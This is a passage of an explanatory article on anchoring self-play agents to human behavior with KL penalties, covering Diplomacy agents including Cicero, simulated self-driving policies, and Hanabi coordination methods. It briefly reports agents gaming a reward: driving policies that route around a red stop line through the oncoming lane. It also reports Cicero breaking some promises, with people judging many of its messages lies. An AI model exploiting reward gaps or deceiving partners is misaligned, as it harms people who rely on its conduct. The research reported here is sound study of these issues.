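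This kind of tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy, where everybody moves at once. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm called piKL, which treats each turn as a small game:

1. A clone of human players proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. For each player, the program estimates how well each set of orders does on average against the other players' choices so far. It then applies the formula above, with the clone as the anchor.
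3. The program draws orders from the updated policies, repeats the second step many times, and averages each player's policies over all the rounds.

The researchers proved that the final policy's divergence from the anchor can't exceed a fixed number divided by λ, so doubling λ halves the limit. They also point out that if the anchor treats all actions as equally likely, the result is a standard economic model of imperfect players, who make mistakes but make serious ones less often. piKL replaces the assumption of equal likelihood with evidence about which mistakes people make.

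In no-press Diplomacy at λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone, and its score against six copies of the clone was 1.4 times the clone's. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. A mild penalty made the agent stronger in this setting, probably because its opponents, which were all programs, also played like people. By comparison, DORA's most probable orders matched those of human players only 29.1% of the time.

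### Different values of λ for different players

piKL assumes that everyone sticks to human custom equally closely. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin and colleagues, drops this assumption in an algorithm called DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In each round of planning, the program draws a value of λ for each player from a probability distribution. For most turns it used 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. A player with a λ of 0.1 follows human habits closely, while one with 0.0001 takes almost any opportunity to gain. The agent doesn't know which type it is facing, so it prepares for a mixture.

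When the agent chooses its own orders, it uses only the lowest λ, 0.0001. The λ it assigns to other players helps predict what they will do, and people mostly follow human habits. Its own λ determines how well it responds to that prediction, and copying people's mistakes wouldn't help. On the first turn, though, it uses a λ of 0.01 for itself, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

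With separate values of λ, the earlier methods become special cases:

| λ for the other players | λ for the agent | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | Behavioral clone |
| Very large | Zero | Best response to the clone |
| Zero | Zero | Ordinary equilibrium, which DORA approximates |
| Mixed | Very low | DiL-piKL |

The second row is the method Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked. Its weakness is that a clone makes blunders people rarely make, and an agent trained against it learns to rely on them. DiL-piKL makes a blunder less likely the more it would hurt the player.

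In the game with A and B, using separate λ values for the agent and its partner also avoids the trade-off between improving on people and keeping their convention. If the agent predicts its partner with λ = 0.5, it expects B about 99% of the time, wherever the calculation started. If its own λ is very low, it then always chooses B and earns the full 0.855 with people.

The last step was to use DiL-piKL during training as well as play, a method called RL-DiL-piKL. The training loop is nearly the same as DORA's, except that DiL-piKL replaces the search for an ordinary equilibrium. The networks change as the agent learns, but the anchor stays fixed. Training this way also teaches the agent to judge positions better. For example, a position that is safe only with accurate defense looks lost if the agent expects both sides to play like the clone, but not if it expects them to play like competent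 people.

The researchers used this method to train two agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low. During training, the players' λ was either 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High, and either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in 200 games of no-press Diplomacy with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and a best response to the clone played 50 games each. The ranks below come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country played, and cover the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games.

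| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| Best response to the clone | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

A person who averaged 25% over 13 games ranked second. Two other people averaged higher than both versions of Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other only one.

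The researchers caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than the best response to the clone. Diplodocus-High led the best response by 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6 on that difference. Its 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error, so the evidence that human data helped is much stronger. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

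Games between programs gave clearer results. In a mixed population of agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% on average and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for the best-response agent and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of about 1 point. Most of the other agents used human data, and several used DiL-piKL, so the population may have favored the method.

The researchers also tracked how well each agent's network predicted human orders during training, using about 630 games that the clone had not learned from. DORA and an agent that started from the clone but had no penalty both moved away from human play. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than the tournament does, because the unpenalized agent and Diplodocus-High both started from the clone.

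Three expert players each reviewed seven games by every agent without knowing which agent had played. Each expert chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low, and one of them called its play exceptional, while the third found it "very weak". Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

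The experts' comments suggest what went wrong with the other agents. They said DORA picked fights with too many neighbors, and one thought it didn't account for people wanting revenge. The best response to the clone signaled friendship to everyone at once, and one expert pointed out that players learn nothing from an offer to work with all of them.

### Cicero and negotiation

No-press Diplomacy leaves out negotiation. An agent that negotiates has to use a human language, so self-play alone isn't enough. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero, an agent that combines a language model with this kind of planning. They trained the language model on text from the internet, then on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games.

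Cicero's plans and messages influence each other. A clone reads the board and the conversation and predicts what each player will do, and its prediction serves as the anchor. DiL-piKL then adjusts the prediction according to what each player stands to gain. Cicero chooses the action with the highest

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

with λ = 0.003, a lower value than it uses to predict the others. The chosen action and the action it hopes for from its partner go to the language model, which writes a message that fits them. Filters then remove many messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.

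In one situation, Cicero, playing France, had proposed to England that they stop fighting, and its next move depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defenses in place. When England agreed on condition that Cicero give up two positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were, because meeting the full request would have left it too vulnerable. A model trained only to imitate human play is less reliable at responding to such messages, since it can pick up accidental links between what people write and what they do.

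Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who weren't specifically told that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. In a test of its messages, experts judged that 93% were consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it would affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game.

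The score alone doesn't show how much Cicero's conversation contributed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 24 further games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. They asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, to see whether messages changed their minds. Cicero won 20 of the games, but people adopted only 10.9% of the moves it tried to persuade them to make, compared with 21.1% when another person suggested them.

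People also trusted Cicero less. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. By the researchers' automatic measure, Cicero broke its promises to people less often (0.76% of messages) than they broke theirs (1.2% to 1.5%), though only about half of the broken promises the measure flagged were real. People admitted to lying more often to Cicero (273 of about 5,150 messages, or 5.3%) than to one another (45 of about 2,280, or 2.0%).

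These players knew that some of their opponents were programs and became good at telling which, so some of the distrust may have been a reaction to playing against a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only some copies could exchange messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero already plan in the same way, so messages may help them less than they help people. Still, both experiments suggest that Cicero won mainly through its tactics, and that using a penalty to keep its moves close to human play didn't make it a persuasive ally.

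### Later agents built on language models

Language models have since taken over part of the planning as well. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained one to choose orders for one unit at a time in no-press Diplomacy. They trained it to match a policy produced by piKL, with a clone of human players as the anchor. The agent beat Cicero's no-press play with about 1.5% as much game data, although they had to estimate Cicero's data from the computing power it used. General knowledge from text may have replaced much of the self-play, but the method still used the human anchor.

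In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model by reinforcement learning on the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward counted supply centers gained and lost, with a small bonus for sending messages.

In one run, the agent's play improved and its negotiating style changed. The habits that helped distinguish early messages from late ones included adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles and switching to a foreign language mid-conversation. The reward gave no points for either, and neither seems likely to help with human partners. Yan and colleagues didn't train a version with the KL penalty for comparison, so their results can't show whether it would have prevented these changes.

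## Driving: how much human data a self-trained driver needs

Throughout training, the best self-taught agents in Diplomacy stayed close to a model that imitated human players. The same method works in simulated driving with little human data. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues reported that a self-trained driver caused a collision with recorded traffic in 2.1% of scenes, and that using half an hour of recorded human driving cut this to 0.7%.

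Developers can also train a driver purely by imitation, or by self-play with a reward that defines good driving. Both work to some extent, but imitation takes far more human data, and writing the reward takes a lot of work.

### Imitating recorded drivers

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, has about 500,000 nine-second training scenes of recorded traffic, or 52 days of driving. SMART, an imitation model, learns from such recordings by dividing movement into short pieces and predicting each vehicle's next one, much as a language model predicts the next word.

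Cornelisse and colleagues measured how SMART improves with more training data. They let it drive one car while the other cars repeated their recorded movements, and counted the scenes in which SMART caused a collision. It caused one in 25% of scenes after learning from 10 minutes of driving, 12.5% after 30 minutes, 6.9% after 3 hours, 3.3% after 30 hours and 1.6% after all 52 days.

When SMART drove every car, collisions of any kind rose from 4.4% to 6.1%, perhaps because the errors of several cars combined to produce situations that the recordings didn't cover.

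### GIGAFLOW and its nine rewards

Self-play replaces recordings of human driving with simulated practice. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. Copies of one policy trained there without any human driving data, covering 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

Its designers instead used the reward to specify the behavior they wanted, a method called reward engineering. They gave points for reaching waypoints and destinations, for keeping to the lane and its direction, and for moving forward. They took points away for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. The ninth term was a small penalty for each moment spent driving. They switched it off when the car stood still so that the car would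 learn to wait.

Each simulated driver had its own random weights for these terms. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers were also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked at random. Like the varied partners in Overcooked, these drivers kept the policy from relying on others to drive as it did.

GIGAFLOW's policy beat the best specialized programs on three driving benchmarks it had not trained on. In a simulator filled with copies of the policy set to drive safely, the cars averaged over 3 million kilometers between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but unlike the simulated cars, they share the road with human drivers.

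The benchmarks are also weaker evidence about human traffic than they seem. On two of them, simple rules controlled how the other cars reacted. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that on one of these two, nuPlan, a program that only follows its lane and checks for collisions can get a competitive score.

GIGAFLOW avoids human driving data but still relies on human priors. Nothing in self-play alone favors one side of the road, so the reward for driving in the lane's direction supplies a convention that people had already settled. The designers also had to anticipate that long red lights would give agents an incentive to run them, because agents discount rewards that come later. They limited red lights to ten seconds in training and found that the agents also waited at much longer ones.

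### What a hand-written reward can miss

A team in Estonia recently tried a similar method on a map of the city of Tartu, where they hope to use the resulting driver. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that the team's policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of simulated routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93.

Some of the failures came from gaps in the reward. The simulator penalized a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training reward.

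The policy also ignored the lines that mark where drivers on side roads must give way. In 63 test scenes, the car on the main road yielded 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behavior changed in only one scene. No cars crashed, so the policy had learned a way to take turns at intersections that differs from the one people use.

Sisask and colleagues left out a penalty for crossing these lines because a car should cross them without stopping when the road is clear. They wanted the car to yield when necessary, but haven't found a general way to compute whether it did. They suggest learning such behavior from human data. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and got much less training, so scale may explain part of the gap. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, even though its reward term for red lights appears to have been very similar to theirs.

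### Human-Regularized PPO

Even if developers can't define yielding, they can record people doing it. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a behavioral clone on 30 minutes of driving from 200 scenes in the Waymo data. They then trained agents by self-play, with a penalty for driving differently from the clone. They called the method Human-Regularized PPO because it builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.

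The reward was a single point for reaching the destination. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene and lost its chance at the point. The researchers deliberately left out all other rules of good driving so that the agent would have to learn them from this penalty.

They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, with one car under the agent's control and the rest repeating their recorded movements.

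| Training | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions and helped the agent reach its destination more often. The difference between the self-play agents was much smaller when they drove among their own copies, where 8.9% of cars collided without the penalty and 6.4% with it. This suggests the ordinary self-play agent could drive reasonably well, but not around people. In the researchers' sample of videos, agents trained with the penalty kept more distance from other cars and drove more like the cars in the recordings, which helped them anticipate what other cars would do.

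### Two directions of KL divergence

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a slightly different penalty for these agents from the one in Diplomacy. The Diplomacy penalty, KL(π‖τ), averages the gap between the agent's policy π and the anchor τ over the actions the agent takes. Theirs, KL(τ‖π), averages the gap over the actions people take.

Suppose people go first at a certain kind of merge half the time and wait half the time, while the agent goes first 98% of the time. The two divergences are

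KL(τ‖π) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.02) ≈ 1.27

KL(π‖τ) = 0.98 × log(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.5) ≈ 0.60.

If the agent stopped waiting altogether, KL(τ‖π) would become infinite, while KL(π‖τ) would rise only to 0.69. The driving penalty is therefore severe when an agent stops doing something people do. The Diplomacy penalty is the larger of the two when an agent often does something people rarely do. For example, if people went first 98% of the time and the agent only half the time, the two numbers above would swap.

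The direction also changes which policy is best. With the Diplomacy penalty, the agent multiplies the human probability of each action by exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the action's reward and λ is the regularization strength. With the driving penalty, shifting probability between actions stops helping when u(a) + λτ(a)/π(a) equals the same constant k for every action. Solving for the policy gives

π(a) = λτ(a) / (k − u(a)),

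where k takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose going first at the merge earns 0.5 more than waiting, and λ is 0.1. With the Diplomacy penalty, the agent waits only 0.7% of the time. With the driving penalty, it waits 9% of the time.

### SPACeR and a stronger anchor

A clone trained on half an hour of driving drives poorly, so *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a better anchor, a large imitation model of the same family as SMART. During training, this model received the whole scene and gave a probability for every possible next movement of each car, while the agent received only information about its own surroundings. The agent earned more points for movements the model rated as likely, and lost points for departing from the model's probabilities.

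This method uses KL(π‖τ), the same direction as in Diplomacy. It scored 0.741 on Waymo's realism benchmark, which measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings on features such as speed and distance to other cars. Plain self-play scored 0.710 and Human-Regularized PPO 0.716. The comparison doesn't show which direction of the penalty is better, because the anchors also differed.

The anchor did not need to be very realistic. One that scored only 0.636 for realism produced an agent that scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues conclude that the anchor serves as a guide for the agent, not a target to copy exactly. They also found that once the agent had an anchor, removing the reward for reaching the destination did not make its driving less realistic.

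### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues then asked how much human data the anchor needs. They call their method "spiced self-play" because a small amount of human data, like a pinch of spice, changes the result. They trained clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving and used each as an anchor, with the penalty KL(τ‖π). The agents started from random values and practiced for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The agents gained a point for reaching the destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road.

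The table shows how the agents did in 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving toward it. A scene counts as a success if the agent reached its destination in time without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
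|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

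With 30 minutes of human driving, the agent caused a third as many collisions as the self-play agent without an anchor, and fewer than half as many as the imitation model, which learned from 2,500 times as much driving. Using more than 30 minutes made no clear difference to at-fault collisions, since the rates for the three largest anchors are within each other's margins of error.

The anchor also made the remaining collisions less severe. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when an impact changes a vehicle's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour. The agent's velocity changed by more than that in 23.3% of collisions without an anchor, compared with 2.0% with one.

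Besides the 30 minutes of human driving data, the agents used up to 50,000 Waymo recordings, which supplied the road maps, starting positions and destinations for their practice scenes. This information is much easier to collect than good examples of driving, but having more of it greatly reduced collisions. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, an agent with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions 34.6% of the time after practicing in 10 scenes and 2.6% after practicing in 50,000. Without an anchor, the rate fell from 46.2% to 4.9%. As in Overcooked, much of the improvement came from practicing in more varied situations.

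### Why self-trained drivers hurry

Without an anchor, self-play agents mostly followed the same routes as people but drove much too fast. They finished a scene in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, compared with 64 steps with an anchor. Their average distance from the recorded driver's position was 13.3 meters along the direction of travel but only 2.4 meters to the side. An anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 meters.

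The reward had no term for speed, but it still favored faster trips because each step of delay made a reward worth 1% less. A point earned after 38 steps was worth 0.99³⁸, or about 0.68, and a point earned after 64 steps was worth about 0.53. Suppose the slower trip is safe, while the faster one has a probability q of ending in a crash, which loses a point instead of earning one. The faster trip is worth 0.68 × (1 − 2q), which is more than 0.53 as long as q is below about 11%. An agent that maximizes this reward would therefore accept a 10% chance of crashing to save 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

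Drivers usually want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. The recordings contain this preference, so the anchor passed on a human value that the designers hadn't written into the reward. The anchor only partly corrected the agents' haste. Each destination was the driver's last position in a nine-second recording, so the agents with an anchor still tended to arrive earlier than the person had.

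Self-trained drivers can also be too slow. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-play driver trained with more elaborate rewards, and most of its remaining failures were timeouts. The driver kept giving way to others or got stuck until the time ran out. *CounterPlay* restarted each failed attempt from an earlier point and had the policy try again in several driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It kept only the attempts that succeeded without causing new accidents for other cars or making their accidents happen sooner, then trained the policy to imitate them. This fixed a substantial share of the timeouts without any human demonstrations, so human data isn't the only remedy for bad timing.

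### What the anchor cost

The 10-minute anchor raised the total collision rate from 2.7% to 3.9%, even though the agent caused fewer collisions. Subtracting the at-fault collisions shows that those caused by others rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. A likely reason is that replayed cars can't brake, so they hit an agent that hesitates in front of them. Larger anchors reduced the rate of these collisions, and with 30 hours of data it was back to 0.6%.

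The agents with an anchor also left the road more often, in 1.1% to 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% without one. Together, these drawbacks offset most of the benefit in the overall success rate, which was 96.7% without an anchor and 96.8% with the 30-minute one. Leaving the road may be less dangerous than hitting another car, which would make the tradeoff worthwhile, but the success rate counts both equally.

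The imitation model scored highest for realism, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the agent with the 30-minute anchor and 0.680 for ordinary self-play. But it caused more collisions than the agent with the anchor, so a higher realism score does not guarantee safer driving. The benchmark can also mislead by penalizing legal driving. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while their agent legally continued straight along the road and got a low score for its position on the map. When errors in the recordings make a car appear to crash or leave the road, the benchmark can even give higher scores to agents that do the same.

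### Tests without real people

All of these experiments used recordings or programs in place of human drivers. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does, so the tests can't show whether a person would have slowed down, honked or taken advantage of a cautious car. An agent can also adapt too closely to the recordings. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly among replayed traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of such scenes, a lower rate than any agent in the table, but the rate rose to 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

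The results are less favorable to the anchor when other cars react. In the 200 hard scenes, the researchers also tested the agents among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. The agent without an anchor caused collisions 3.8% of the time, and those with anchors between 2.2% and 3.6%. All of them succeeded in about nine scenes out of ten. The anchor's benefit may therefore be smaller than the replay tests suggest, but these cars don't behave much like people, so the results don't show that the anchor is useless in human traffic.

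Distelzweig and colleagues provide evidence that self-play drivers have trouble with unfamiliar traffic. On their set of 1,000 highly interactive scenes, a driver trained by ordinary self-play scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars trained the same way and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. It scored 48.5 among cars controlled by SMART, a model that learned from human driving but can react to other cars, so the replayed cars' inability to react explains only part of the drop. The researchers didn't test a driver with a human anchor.

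The hardest scenes are still difficult for every method. In the 200 most interactive ones, agents with anchors based on at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. According to the text of the paper, they kept the same lead over imitation as before, but its table lists a 2.7% collision rate for the imitation model, so the lead had nearly vanished. The anchored agents still succeeded far more often, in at least 93% of the scenes compared with 43% for the imitation model.

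None of the agents drove on a real road. Most self-play drivers also receive an exact list of nearby objects and their positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a way to close part of this gap by training on simulated camera images.

### Whether copying people copies their faults

An agent anchored to human driving might learn to drive as badly as people do. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-play driver trained without demonstrations, similarly objects that the penalty in Human-Regularized PPO ties the agent to recorded behavior, when it could otherwise explore freely and find something better.

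The agents still improved on their anchors. The clone trained on 30 minutes of driving succeeded in only 37% of the scenes with replayed traffic, while the agent that used it as an anchor succeeded in 96.8%. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment, cars that replayed the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator left the road more than 12% of the time, mainly because of noise in the data, while the agents trained with the penalty left it only 2% to 4% of the time in their training scenes. As in Diplomacy, the penalty still let agents drop human mistakes that lowered their reward enough.

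Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that agents left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger, which they took as a sign that the agents were copying some of the clone's bad actions. The direction of the penalty may contribute to this. Suppose people make a mistake 5% of the time, each mistake loses one point, and λ is 0.1. By the formulas above, an agent would make the mistake about 0.0002% of the time with the Diplomacy penalty and about 0.5% of the time with the driving penalty, because the driving penalty is so large for an agent that entirely gives up any human habit.

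The reward can also correct only the faults it measures, which in the 2026 experiment were crashing, leaving the road and failing to arrive. If drivers in the recordings often pass pedestrians waiting to cross, the agent loses no reward by doing the same, and the penalty encourages it to. A developer who wants the car to stop would have to remove those examples from the data or add a term to the reward.

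## Hanabi: learned human conventions and methods that avoid conventions

A small amount of human data was less useful in the card game Hanabi than in driving, where half an hour of recordings made a self-trained driver noticeably safer in simulated human traffic. In a 2025 comparison, a Hanabi agent trained without any human games averaged 21.04 points out of 25 with humanlike partners, while the best agent trained on a thousand averaged 19.41. An agent trained on about a hundred thousand human games averaged 22.59.

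### Why a hint needs a convention

Two-player Hanabi uses a deck of 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each color from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it plays in the right order. Each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out every card of one color or one number in their partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back for each discard or finished pile. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of zero.

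Hints are scarce. A team that plays all 25 cards can discard at most 17, so it has at most 30 hints: 8 at the start, 17 from discards and 5 from finished piles. Naming the color and number of each played card separately would take 50 hints. One hint can cover several cards, but players still need most hints to convey more than their literal content.

If partners have agreed to name a color only when the card is playable, a hint that a player's newest card is green also means "play it". Many players on the website hanab.live follow a written collection of such agreements, the H-Group conventions. Under these, a hint can mean that a partner should play a card or keep one they were about to discard, depending partly on where the card sits in the hand. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player games from the site. On average,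 players knew only 44% of the colors and numbers of the cards they played, and had to infer from conventions and earlier moves that the cards were safe.

Programs can learn their own conventions and play extremely well with copies of themselves, and the best average 24.61 points. But in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Hu and colleagues later trained 12 agents with a stronger self-play method called SAD. These agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent named a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second".

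### Other-Play: no arbitrary choices between equal options

The SAD agents failed when they played together partly because the rules treat all five colors alike. If one pair uses a green hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard your oldest", another pair is just as likely to do the reverse.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues illustrated with ten levers, makes such codes useless during training. It shuffles the color names separately for each player in every game, so a card that looks green to one copy may look blue to the other. The agent maximizes

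the average over all relabelings φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where J is the team's score and φ(π) is the agent's own policy with the labels swapped. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls a particular lever worth 1 matches its relabeled copy only one time in nine, so it earns 0.11 on average and learns to pull the 0.9 lever instead.

Other-Play trains Hanabi agents with the five colors randomly relabeled between partners, so a partner correctly reads a code that depends on the word "green" only one time in five. A code based on numbers still works, because a 1 and a 2 have different roles in the game. Other-Play agents learn to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card.

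The best Other-Play agents averaged 22.07 with separately trained partners. Much of that improvement came from an extra training task, predicting whether the agent's own cards were playable. Without Other-Play, this task raised the SAD agents' average from 2.52 to 17.65. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost its last life. They lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games, respectively.

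Other-Play needs no data from human games, but it assumes that a sensible stranger won't rely on an arbitrary choice between interchangeable options. People often do. Left and right are interchangeable on an empty road, yet people in a given country keep to one side and expect visitors to do the same. Other-Play's designers must also specify which options are interchangeable, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn this, including equivalences that go beyond swapping labels. Other-Play also doesn't rule out every arbitrary code. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colors are shuffled.

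### Off-Belief Learning: reading moves literally

Off-Belief Learning (OBL) prevents agents from reading any hidden meaning into a move, at least in the first stage. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, but plans as if both players will act well from now on. If the partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green, because a random player would have been just as likely to point out an unplayable green card.

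The paper illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points.

Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code for the animal and score 10. With partners from other training runs, they score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, because some runs use the light for a cat and others for a dog. Under off-belief learning (OBL), Bob treats the light as random, so guessing has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and he takes 0.5 for not guessing instead. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier so that Bob can see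 the animal. She removes the barrier, and separately trained pairs all score 5.

An agent trained as a best response to a random partner doesn't find this solution. It expects Bob to act at random even after he sees the pet, so it ends the game for 1 point. OBL avoids this because it assumes that only past actions were random.

Developers can then add conventions one level at a time. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them. Level 1 agents tend to point out useful facts, so a level 2 agent takes a hint as a sign that the card matters. A level 3 agent interprets past moves as if a level 2 agent had made them, and so on. In theory each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same strategy. The table shows average scores in Hanabi.

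| Method | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A level 1 team can get almost 21 points without any conventions. Both the color and the number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. The higher levels relied more on inference, and level 4 was the most like the human clone in how it decided to play cards.

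OBL also assumes a sensible partner who knows the rules, shares useful facts, and reasons only a few steps about what others meant, as people usually do in experiments that Hu and colleagues cite. It doesn't account for habits that the rewards don't explain. In the game with conventions A and B, for example, an OBL agent that moves second without seeing the first choice treats that choice as random. It therefore picks A, which has a slightly higher reward, and does badly with people who nearly always choose B. The researchers also acknowledge that people adapt to a partner during a game and discard in predictable ways, and OBL captures neither.

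### How people rated their partners

For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people each play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. Scores didn't differ significantly between the two agents, but people preferred SmartBot on every question in the final survey except the one about mental effort, where opinion was split. One participant scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

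The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play worse than the 10 less experienced ones did. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognizing familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained of giving the agent information "and he just throws it away".

A larger trial complicates the conclusion that people want a partner with human conventions built in. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. OBL agents, which were trained without human games, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork and scored higher with people than Other-Play did. The trial didn't include agents trained on human games because their developers hadn't released them.

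Scores with people correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered too. Participants could press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they flagged a card the agent had played, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. An agent can avoid such mistakes without knowing any human conventions.

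### piKL3: learning the conventions from people

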